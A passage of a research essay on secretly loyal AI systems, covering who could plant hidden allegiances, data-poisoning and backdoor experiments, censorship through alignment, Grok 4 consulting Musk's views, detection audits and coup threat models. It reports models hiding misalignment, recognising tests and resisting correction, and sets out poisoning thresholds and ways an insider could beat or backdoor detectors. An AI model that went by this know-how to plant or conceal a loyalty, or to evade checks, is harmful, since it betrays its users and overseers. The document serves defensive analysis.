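That judgment now looks out of date, at least for the separate abilities. Pistillo and colleagues, writing in November 2026, report that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response, and are getting better at hiding misalignment. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Agents can also sustain long projects. In one at Anthropic, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. None of this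 evidence comes from a model with a hidden principal, and Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kinds of loyalty. But if someone tried to create such a loyalty today and failed, the model's lack of ability would no longer be the obvious explanation, and the difficulty might lie in giving it the right aim.

Banerjee and Aarne suspect that this difficulty will shrink without any new technique. They think the difference between a simple backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty comes mainly from how capable the model is, so poisoned data that produces a crude bias in one model might produce a scheming agent in a better one. If they are right, a plotter could wait for more capable models. They are less sure that an outsider could shape a loyalty precisely enough by planting text on the public internet, since the outsider can't control which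 text the developer keeps or what the model learns from it.

Precision matters a great deal when someone edits a model's loyalties to seize power. Suppose a model has learned to serve "the chief executive", and the installer holds that job. Tests can't easily reveal whether the model is loyal to the person or to the office, because it would behave the same way in both cases while the installer stays in the post. If the board dismisses the installer, such models might take orders from the replacement. A saboteur may be content with an edit that works often enough, but someone who plans a coup has only one chance, and so needs almost as much assurance as a developer who is removing a dangerous goal.

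Filan raised a related concern with Davidson, that a model able to hide its loyalty from everyone else could also be hiding a different goal from its principal. A company head who was 95% sure of the model's loyalty would still face a 1 in 20 chance of handing power to an AI system with its own aims, and might prefer not to risk a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because a company that had already decided to release the model would have accepted most of that risk. But he conceded that a coup would probably require deploying the model in the armed forces sooner and more widely than the company otherwise would, so fear of misalignment could deter a plotter.

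Reliable goal editing would remove much of that fear. An installer who could find the setting, change it and confirm the result would know whom the model served. Fewer people would need to take part, since there might be no large set of suspicious training examples to write or review. Goal editing would probably add to the danger Forethought describes mainly by making a loyalty easier to install and safer for the principal to rely on.

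### Who could install a loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne compare the people and systems that might tamper with a model. The table separates executives from other staff, whom they treat as one group of insiders.

| Possible installer | Access | Motive | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Can override security controls and present unusual access as a business need | Personal power, especially after a sudden jump in what AI can do | Prosecution, but weak checks inside the company |
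| Engineers and researchers | Work directly with training data and weights | Ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign state | Prosecution, and access limited to their own work |
| States | Hacking, recruiting staff or compromising suppliers | Military advantage, intelligence and sabotage | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |
| Misaligned AI systems | Whatever access the company gives them, which may include work on their successors | Preserving or spreading their own goals | The limits of the environment they run in |

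They also consider terrorists, who would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data, and criminals, who can make money more easily from ransomware or stolen data.

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, while Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Banerjee and Aarne are rating every kind of tampering, including simple sabotage. A foreign intelligence service that wants American software to contain more flaws doesn't need a model with a broad loyalty. It would also have to keep its access secret long enough to install such a model and check that it worked, whereas an executive has a legitimate reason to be there.

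Banerjee and Aarne rate states as more likely attackers but single out executives, largely because the usual defences against insiders assume that someone more senior is watching. Executives can overrule the security team and may influence how the company reviews their conduct. Banerjee and Aarne also expect the temptation to peak when AI suddenly becomes much more powerful, which is when rules are most likely to lag behind. Engineers have their own advantages, since they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention. Davidson thinks the best-placed staff are those who shape a model's personality and values late in training, because they could add another training stage without reporting it. As AI took over these employees' work, their position would weaken and the chief executive's would grow stronger.

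Davidson doubts that a successful executive would begin with a plan to overthrow the government. He finds it more plausible that someone who already has a lot of power would keep seeking a little more, with a respectable reason each time. The company might keep an impressive new capability to itself, or write rules that give its leaders the final say over what its AI does, and call either one a safety measure. The executive would face an obvious choice to seize power only near the end, perhaps when an AI adviser offered a plan that seemed certain to work.

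People at Volkswagen drifted into something similar. Engineers there wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made cars run cleanly only during them. The scheme needed many people, which suggests that colleagues who notice wrongdoing do not always stop it. It was exposed, however, and the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American allegations. Installing a secret loyalty in an AI system would be far more serious than cheating on emissions, but if AI did the technical work, it might not require accomplices.

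### From loyal software to a coup

Having a secretly loyal model is still far from controlling a country. Davidson told Filan that a single general-purpose model is unlikely to run every drone and robot directly. An army would have hundreds of specialised systems, and a loyal model would have to help design them so that they all ultimately obeyed one person. Human contractors, or AI from other companies, might notice flaws in the designs. Armed forces already look for foreign spies, and they might look for hidden loyalties in AI as well. Davidson says making all these systems loyal might prove impossible.

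But a plotter may not need all of those systems. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it will. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most wait to see who is winning. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army is behind them, and if nobody contradicts them, the army starts to back them. On this account, 10% of an automated force could be enough if it is secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% does nothing in a crisis.

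AI advisers with hidden loyalties could have a similar effect without any robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few of their superiors hack it, and it tells all the officers at once that the coup has wide support and is already over. If the system were secretly loyal to someone, that person would have the same power without hacking anything.

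Keeping power is harder than seizing it. Protests and strikes have defeated coups, partly because soldiers are reluctant to fire on their fellow citizens. Automated forces might fire, but a strike would still hurt the new rulers until AI and robots could do most of the country's work. The full scenario therefore requires automation to spread well beyond the AI companies, and people would have years to see this coming.

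Davidson declined to give 80,000 Hours a percentage for the chance that a tiny group would seize control of the United States, but said he could not confidently put it below 1%. A few months later, he told Filan that the chance was about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders would try to increase their own influence. He was less sure that anyone would take the extreme step of installing a secret loyalty, or that it would work. Two uncertain steps at 40% each would give 16%, which he treated as roughly the same range. He also wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company or a president might make the attempt.

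Davidson's 10% estimate means he still expects that a coup won't happen. His main reason is that power is widely distributed today, and almost everyone who has some would lose it in a coup, so they have an interest in agreeing on safeguards early. The 10% also covers much more than secret loyalties, including a president who openly takes control of AI, claims a legal right to do so and defeats opponents along the way. Davidson notes that such a president would have a much easier technical task than a company, because the president wouldn't need to hide the AI's loyalty.

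## The view that open control by owners and governments is the greater danger

People who already have authority over a model can skip the hardest part of installing a loyalty, which is hiding it. A government can pass a law on what chatbots may say, and a company can decide what its own product will say. On this view, better control over a model's values mainly serves whoever controls the model, by law or in practice, so the main harm can happen openly.

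*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It concerns alignment methods, which developers use to make a model behave as intended. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

### How safeguards become tools of censorship

Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts it, often without the user's knowledge. A developer can do either at several stages of a model's lifecycle.

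| Stage | What the developer changes | Access and cost | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first training | Which text the model learns from | The whole training process, at very high cost | Fundamental |
| Later training | The weights, using preferred answers or written guidelines | The weights, at moderate to high cost | Persistent, though further training can undo it |
| While the model runs | Hidden instructions, or a filter on the answers | The running system, at little cost | Superficial |

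Filtering the training text is the most thorough way to censor a model, because the model can't describe an event it never read about unless someone supplies the information later. In later training, a developer can teach the model to refuse certain questions, or can recruit people who share the developer's ideology to rate the model's answers, so that the model learns to promote it.

The most detailed evidence comes from China. Companies there filter out text that conflicts with official values and keep lists of forbidden keywords. The internet regulator reportedly requires each developer to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched the model Yi-large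 write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter had caught it.

These numbers measure how much work the regulator demands, not how far the models change what people believe. The effects reach beyond China, however. Several studies that Ball and Hackemann cite found that Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese government influence had shaped so much of the available text in that language. The developers need not have intended this or even known about it.

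In the documented cases, companies and governments used filtered data, ordinary training, prompts and output filters, and none edited a model's internals. The cases therefore support the claim that open control needs no new science, but they are not direct evidence about goal editing. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok to be more "politically incorrect", Grok also produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. The risk of such embarrassment gives owners who rely on crude control a reason for restraint. Goal editing could remove that reason if it let them change one disposition and leave the rest of the model intact.

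### How allegiance narrows

An open loyalty can develop gradually. Suppose a hospital leaks patients' records and asks an AI assistant to draft a public statement. The leak came from a fault in software made by the assistant's developer, whose chief executive had ignored a warning about it.

An assistant that put the public and the law first would urge the hospital to tell patients promptly and explain the cause. One that put the customer first would help the hospital play down the leak if the hospital wanted to. One that put the developer first would draw attention away from the faulty software. One loyal to the chief executive might admit that the software was at fault but leave out the warning, harming the company's reputation to protect its leader.

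Developers can have good reasons for each step towards making an AI system serve a narrower set of interests. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and a developer may not want to overrule them. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

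The step from customer to company can follow from ordinary business. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* reports that since early 2025, Amazon, Google and five other companies have built their own agents into browsers and apps for tasks such as ordering groceries and managing personal finances. A company whose agent shops for a customer may also sell groceries, or take money from firms that do. The last step, from obeying an institution to obeying its leader, is easy to miss because a leader normally speaks for the institution, so the change can happen without anyone rewriting the rule.

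Forethought describes how this could happen in an army. As tension with a rival power grows, military officials buy robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief, and there is great pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots therefore carry out his illegal orders, including orders that help him stage a coup.

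Everyone in this story acts openly, and the head of state may not be planning a coup when he makes his demand. He has real authority over the army, so it is hard to specify how the robots should respond. A robot that refused every legally doubtful order would be of little use in a war. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what the law requires, and a robot may not know enough to judge. Forethought adds that the military AI of 2025 only followed instructions and left legal judgments to human operators, so giving machines the right to refuse would be a large change that many officers might resist.

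### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users noticed that the model sometimes deferred to Musk, looking up his opinion before answering. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in its response concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on several controversial topics.

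Willison (2025) reproduced this behaviour on the first attempt by asking Grok, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok's displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel". But the behaviour was inconsistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

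Willison doubted the obvious explanation, a hidden instruction. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI placed before each conversation. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

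xAI gave much the same account on 15 July, explaining that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align with them. By then xAI had added a note to the prompt calling this behaviour undesirable and promising "a fix to the underlying model", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports. A later version of the prompt instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

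The company's explanation that the behaviour was an accident fits what outsiders saw, especially the different result when Willison stopped asking for Grok's own view. But a company has an interest in calling such behaviour an accident, and outsiders could not inspect the training, so they could not rule out that something in it encouraged the deference. Grok 4 showed undisclosed deference to one person, but the evidence does not establish that anyone intended it, which the definition of a secret loyalty requires.

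Users caught the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches. If the model had learned Musk's opinions in training, it would not have needed to search for them, and its answers would have been harder to trace to him. Musk has also tried to shape Grok openly, which is at least as relevant to the danger of open control. He publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as birth rates and left-wing violence, and Ball and Hackemann write that the model's tone changed quickly after xAI intervened.

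### Whether openness is enough

Kwon and colleagues cite the Grok case in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, but they consider open loyalties more manageable than secret ones. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny "can possibly address" a loyalty that a company has written down, whereas a secret one escapes all three and needs technical solutions. The Grok case gives this some support, since xAI changed the prompt within days of the behaviour becoming public, and dissatisfied users could go to a competitor.

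Scrutiny works less well when the person who controls the model also controls the press, the regulator or government purchasing. China's rules for AI output are public, so the models' allegiance is known, but Western models are not available there as an alternative. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential instructions first, with minimal checks on legality. Everyone knows whom the systems serve, and the press protests and officials resign. The president goes ahead anyway, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

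Market pressure can also spread censorship. A company that wants to sell in China has to follow Chinese censorship rules, and Ball and Hackemann warn that it might apply them to all its users to avoid the cost of separate versions. They also think the American constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a model to censor, but that its protection of free speech might shield a private owner who used a model to manipulate people. Kwon and colleagues are probably right about a company that has strong rivals and faces a free press, but their argument is much weaker for a government that can ban the alternatives, or for a company that a government depends on.

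The first of Ball and Hackemann's three recommendations is verifiable alignment, which would let users check for themselves which values a model has been given and what information it suppresses. Developers would disclose their methods and data at least to independent auditors, and researchers would build standard tests that work without a developer's cooperation. Existing tests mostly cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese censorship or left-right politics in one country.

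The second is to keep a variety of models and providers available, so that people can reject a biased one. They count fewer than 10 providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. Forethought similarly proposes that armies buy AI from several providers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

The third recommendation is to raise awareness among users and especially researchers. Many AI conferences ask authors to discuss the social effects of their work, but a study of such statements from 2020 found that most were superficial. The guidelines for the conference where Ball and Hackemann presented their paper let authors use a stock sentence if the effects are well established. Better statements might influence what researchers publish, but they would not change who controls a finished model.

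All three measures work best where the law still binds those in power. Ball and Hackemann admit that the debate has no answer yet for cases where the state itself is the malicious actor. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but expects some to survive because no one can remove them alone. It also thinks that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never consider it.

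Some people see jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as insurance against censorship, like the private networks people in repressive countries use to reach blocked websites. Ball and Hackemann describe this argument without endorsing it, and they oppose halting alignment research because unaligned models also do serious harm. The argument applies especially to goal editing, because users can often talk a model out of a trained refusal but might have no way around a reliably edited value.

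### The difficulty of defining a neutral model

A regulator who wants to forbid slanted models has to decide what an unslanted one would do. All alignment suppresses or alters some output, and societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. The comparison Grok wrote for Willison, for example, listed arguments for Israel and for the Palestinians, then added a column headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality". In that column, Grok wrote that Palestinian leaders had perpetuated the conflict by rejecting partition, which many people would not accept as neutral.

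Ball and Hackemann do not think any single model can be fully neutral, but they hope that a variety of models, like a variety of newspapers, will come close. Under their definition of misuse, which does not depend on neutrality, developers or governments misuse alignment if they violate internationally recognised human rights, or if they serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decisions. An auditor can also check for slant without first deciding on the ideal answer, by swapping names or languages and comparing the model's answers. This comparison would miss a slant that affected every answer equally.

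### Published rules against concentrating power

Some developers have published values that would forbid their AI systems from having the narrowest loyalties. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." If the training works, Claude would refuse such a request from the company's own chief executive.

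OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The company has also promised never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That rules out one easy way to slant a model, but a developer can also slant it through training. In a separate statement of principles from April 2026, OpenAI promises to resist the use of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", according to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI publishes principles for a future it is building*. This promise covers the company's conduct and doesn't require its models to be able to act on it.

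Anthropic's rule depends heavily on the word "illegitimate". Forethought's head of state is the lawful commander of the army, and its president has the courts' permission, so a model would have to judge an order illegitimate even though the authorities had approved it. The model might also fail to follow the rule. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always match the document's ideals.

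Critics doubt that such documents can restrain the companies that write them. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as an alignment tool, not a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs or a source of legal liability. An article in Lawfare argues that the real power lies with the corporation that builds and configures the model. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but points out that it does not establish who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. A leader who wanted Claude's help could therefore try to have the rule removed before asking. Ball and Hackemann note that written guidelines are easier to revise than training based on people's ratings, because the company does not have to collect new ratings.

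## The view that understanding a model favours its defenders

Written rules restrain a company only if someone can check that its models follow them. Some researchers expect these checks to become easier as people learn more about how models work internally. They think this knowledge will help those who want a trustworthy model more than those who want to tamper with one. If so, research that leads towards goal editing could reduce the danger of hidden loyalties, even though it would also give better tools to anyone trying to install them.

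### A test borrowed from biosecurity

Marius Hobbhahn took the idea of a defender's advantage from pandemic prevention researchers, who know that work on viruses can also help people use them as weapons. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how to stop it, does badly by this standard. The dangerous virus is certain to exist once they have made it, but the vaccine may never work. Even if it does, an attacker could probably alter the virus to evade it, or release the virus before enough people are vaccinated.

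A vaccine against a whole family of viruses does much better, because developing it doesn't require creating a dangerous strain and it may protect against strains nobody has seen. Stockpiles of protective equipment and spare vaccine factories also do well. A fast pandemic could reach much of the world within about 100 days, and these preparations would slow it without giving an attacker anything useful.

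For AI, Hobbhahn asks whether a tool does more to make systems safe than to make them more capable. He thinks most interpretability tools do. A developer who finds that a model is dangerous can switch it off at once, but turning the same finding into a more capable model takes further work. Researchers can use the tools on small models or models still in training, so they don't need to build or release anything more powerful. Developers can also improve capabilities by trial and error, but they probably have to look inside a model to confirm that it has learned the right goal. He is less sure that the tools will become fast enough for developers to react to dangerous changes during training.

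General methods pass this test most clearly. One example is the study of circuits, groups of connected components that carry out a task together, which began with image models and later spread to language models. Research into a single phenomenon may not pass. Hobbhahn's example is Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Hobbhahn thought the analysis might eventually help developers train models faster, but he supported publishing it. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least because it concerned toy models far from the leading systems.

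The test's result is less reassuring when the danger is a planted goal. A tool that only reads goals still passes, because an attacker would need another tool to change them. But a tool that sets goals can plant a loyalty as easily as remove one. Defenders would then need either better tools for reading goals than attackers have for setting them, or access that attackers lack.

### Banerjee's five advantages

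Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have advantages. He contrasts a secretly loyal model with a human sleeper agent, who can plot silently, keep private notes and meet accomplices unobserved. Developers can read a model's written reasoning and deny it any private way to communicate. Banerjee likens this to watching a spy's thoughts through a permanent brain monitor. He expects monitoring to get harder as models improve, and thinks a superintelligent model might evade it completely.

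The table lists his five advantages and the main conditions each one needs.

| Advantage | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Defenders can rehearse the attack by installing a loyalty themselves and studying the traces it leaves. | Access to the weights, a good idea of the installer's method, and at least as much skill and computing power |
| Defenders can monitor people instead of models, because an installer who uses AI to do the technical work must tell it what to do. | Complete records of what everyone asks the company's AI systems to do |
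| Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check one another. | Several independent companies with models of similar ability |
| Catching an installer once may be enough, because the company can fire them, exclude them and retrain the model. | Training records that link the loyalty to a person, and someone willing to act on them |
| There are few likely principals, so defenders can test for each one. | Realistic tests, repeated on each new version, and enough time to run them before release |

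Banerjee calls the first advantage a weak claim. He thinks it possible, but not necessarily likely, that a method for installing loyalties would come with a way to detect them. One reason for hope is that installers would usually want to confirm that a loyalty had taken hold, so they would need some way to detect it.

The second advantage depends on Banerjee's forecast that installing a sophisticated loyalty will be too hard for one researcher without a lot of help from AI. The researcher would have to give the AI fairly specific instructions in ordinary language, which monitors could understand even if they could no longer follow the AI's own work. A researcher who managed to do the work without AI would leave no such instructions.

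A loyalty planted nine months into a year-long training run has to survive three more months of legitimate training. Banerjee argues that the installer would therefore also have to make the model resist correction. Planting the loyalty at the end of training avoids this problem, but companies now keep training their models after release, so it may still have to survive later updates. A late change does leave defenders less time for testing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests on every saved version of a model and keeping signed records of its training data, settings and results. To catch a last-minute change, a company would also have to delay release until it had tested the final version.

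Banerjee concludes that installed loyalties are easier to defend against than goals a model acquires by accident. This is a weaker claim than saying defenders have the upper hand over installers, and he doesn't say that defence is easy. He is not confident that leading companies have the monitoring, record-keeping and security his argument requires. He thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable company to check its models. He also wants research on whether developers could train a model to resist having a loyalty inserted. His aim is deterrence, which requires a real chance of detection and institutions that would punish the installer.

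### Testing a list of possible principals

Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in the United States, allied countries and hostile states, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the existence of a specific principal a "distinct but tractable defensive foothold".

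Suppose that auditors list 50 principals and write 20 scenarios for each. Every scenario comes in two versions, one about the principal and one about a matched control, a similar person or organisation that the auditors have no reason to suspect. In one scenario, for example, the model summarises a report on an accident at a factory. The factory belongs to the principal in one version and to a comparable business owner in the other. The auditors then have

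50 principals × 20 scenarios = 1,000 paired tests

or 2,000 conversations, and more if they repeat each test because the model's answers vary.

For each pair, a judge decides whom the model treated better. If the model has no loyalty, each principal should come out ahead in about 10 of the 20 scenarios. A given principal has about a 0.6% chance of coming out ahead in 16 or more by luck. But with 50 principals and independent results, a neutral model has about a 26% chance of appearing loyal to at least one of them. Requiring 18 out of 20 reduces that chance to about 1%.

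Neither threshold would catch a narrow loyalty that affects only two of the scenarios. The principal would come out ahead in those two and in about half of the other 18, for a total of about 11, which looks like chance. Writing better scenarios helps only if the auditors can guess when the loyalty would matter. When Lamerton and Roger had an automated auditor replace the politician their model secretly served with four other politicians, the auditor found a clear difference only if it also knew what activated the loyalty.

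Choosing the controls is also difficult. In one of Lamerton and Roger's models, the loyalty partly spread to politicians similar to the intended one. If auditors drew their controls from that group, the model would favour some of the controls too, and the difference would shrink. If they chose people less similar to the intended politician, the model might treat them differently for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

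The list is short, but each entry takes a lot of work to test. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that someone who suspects a particular trigger can enter it and see what happens, whereas testing for a loyalty requires many different situations. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests a shortcut. A model that takes orders from its principal needs some way to recognise them, such as a password or a fact only they would know, so auditors could try impersonating the principal and watch what the model does. The impersonation would have to be realistic, because a competent installer would probably have prepared the model for obvious attempts.

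The 1,000 tests cover only 50 possible principals, so a model loyal to an engineer nobody had thought to list could pass them all. The auditors might still detect it if they happened to use that engineer as a control, because the model would then favour the control. Testing 2,000 insiders in the same way would take 40,000 paired tests. Even testing everyone on a complete list could miss a model that served its principal through an intermediary.

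Defenders who can look inside a model may still need a list of possible principals to check for. *LoyalLens*, a small software project, used a direction in the activations to perfectly separate a loyal model from a closely matched control. But the direction it found for one principal did not work for others, so its developers claim only to detect loyalty to a particular principal.

### When the defender is the attacker

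Most of these advantages assume that the defender and the installer are different people. A company can most easily meet the conditions in the table because it has the weights, the training records, the computing power and control over when to release the model. Its leaders would have the same resources if they wanted to install a loyalty. Banerjee names company leaders and states as the installers who worry him most. He expects senior executives to be among the last people AI replaces.

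Better detection could even help such leaders, because they could use the company's detector to check their work. Suppose it catches 90% of hidden loyalties. An outsider with one attempt has a 10% chance of escaping it. An executive who can privately test ten versions, each with an independent 10% chance, will find at least one that passes about 65% of the time:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real versions would not be independent, since a detector that caught one might catch others like it. But the executive could also learn from each failure, which would improve the odds.

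Someone who controls training could also tamper with the detector. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a filter that screens a model for harmful content. The filter was otherwise still robust enough that adversarial testing could miss the backdoor. If the people able to plant one also control the records of who changed the filter, investigators may find no record of the tampering.

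Even if someone found the loyalty, the leader could claim it was an accident. Models can pick up deference to their makers without anyone intending it, which is how xAI explained Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that a loyalty is less incriminating if its principal appears prominently in the training data, as the head of a famous company would. A loyalty that seemed designed to avoid detection would be harder to pass off as an accident.

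Outside auditors can restore some of the advantage if they keep their tests secret. The executive could not then rehearse against those tests, and would be closer to the position of the outsider with one attempt. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate. The auditors would still depend on the company for access to the weights, and would need some assurance that it would release the model they had examined. Hobbhahn suggests sharing risky interpretability results with only a select group. This would make it harder for others to misuse the results, but if everyone in the group worked for the company, outsiders could not use them to check its leaders.

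Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy systems from several developers and use each one to check the others' work, which requires less cooperation from any one company. This works best when a correct answer exists, as with flaws in code. On policy questions, honest models may give different answers for many reasons, so a slight slant towards one person would be hard to notice. A loyalty planted through text on the public internet could also reach several companies' systems, if such an imprecise method worked.

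Within the company, dividing access among employees could make it harder for a leader to act alone. Banerjee and Aarne propose that different teams work on different parts of the filters that screen training data, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They also suggest planting known bad examples to test whether the filters still catch them, which could reveal that someone had weakened one. But they acknowledge that dividing the work slows it down and concentrates power in the few people who still know how everything fits together. If the company's leaders are among those few, dividing the work could strengthen their position. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that strict limits on access to training systems apply to executives too.

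## Does goal editing add to what training and data poisoning already allow?

People with access to a company's training systems can already change how its models behave. A reliable goal editor would add little to the danger if an ordinary training run can install a hidden objective, but it might add a great deal if training can install only crude behaviours.

Someone who wants to tamper with a model has four main ways to do it. An outsider can publish text online and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining, the long first stage of training. An insider or a hacker can alter the smaller, mostly private datasets the developer uses for later training. Someone with write access to the weights can change them directly, and goal editing would be one way to do this. Someone who can replace the file the developer runs can swap in a different model.

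The table compares the channels as they stand today, without a reliable goal editor.

| Channel | Access needed | Precision | Breadth of what it can install | Traces left | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | None inside the company | Low, because the attacker can't control what survives filtering or what the model learns from it | Fixed responses and simple preferences | Planted documents in the training data, which may look ordinary | Some fixed responses survive later training, while preferences fade |
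| Poisoning private data | The company's training datasets | Higher, because the attacker can study the filters and choose the examples | Triggered behaviours, attitudes and possibly broader values | Training examples and access records | Varies greatly with the model and the training method |
| Editing weights directly | Permission to change the weights | Moderate for simple traits | Simple traits such as refusal | No training examples, but a difference from earlier saved versions | Lasts as long as the file, but further training may weaken it |
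| Swapping the model | The place where the company stores or runs its weights | Depends on how the attacker made the replacement | Depends on how the attacker made the replacement | A file that does not match the approved one | Lasts until someone checks the file or the company replaces it |

### What planted web text can do

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of a model's training data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents the backdoor failed, but with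 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models also read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted makes a model produce gibberish, which is very different from giving it a goal. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

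Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poison, then trained them on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so those scores did not reveal the backdoor.

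That success took about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how many a useful backdoor would need. The command was also a fixed string of text, and the researchers say it is an open question whether a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings would last as well.

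An outsider also can't be sure that planted text will reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on web pages by multiplying three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For a poisoned comment to reach the final dataset, the page must have a comment section, the comment must survive when software extracts the page's text, and the page must then pass the developer's filters. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation.

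They also planted something closer to a loyalty, a preference for one company over a rival in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The poison shifted the models' preferences, but later training on clean data weakened the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the shift remained in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu's backdoor, by contrast, grew stronger in larger models. The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to be confident about why, but later training on conversations may revise a general preference while leaving a rarely used command intact. If so, an outsider would find it harder to plant a loyalty than a fixed response.

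Developers can search their data for poison, though they may not recognise it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data, with the aim of helping dataset owners detect unauthorised use. The response was only a few tokens long and the method required knowledge of the model's design, so the experiment falls far short of planting a hidden objective. But it shows that searching the data for the planted behaviour can fail.

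### The reported poisoning of DeepSeek

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks of this kind are already happening outside the laboratory. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories.

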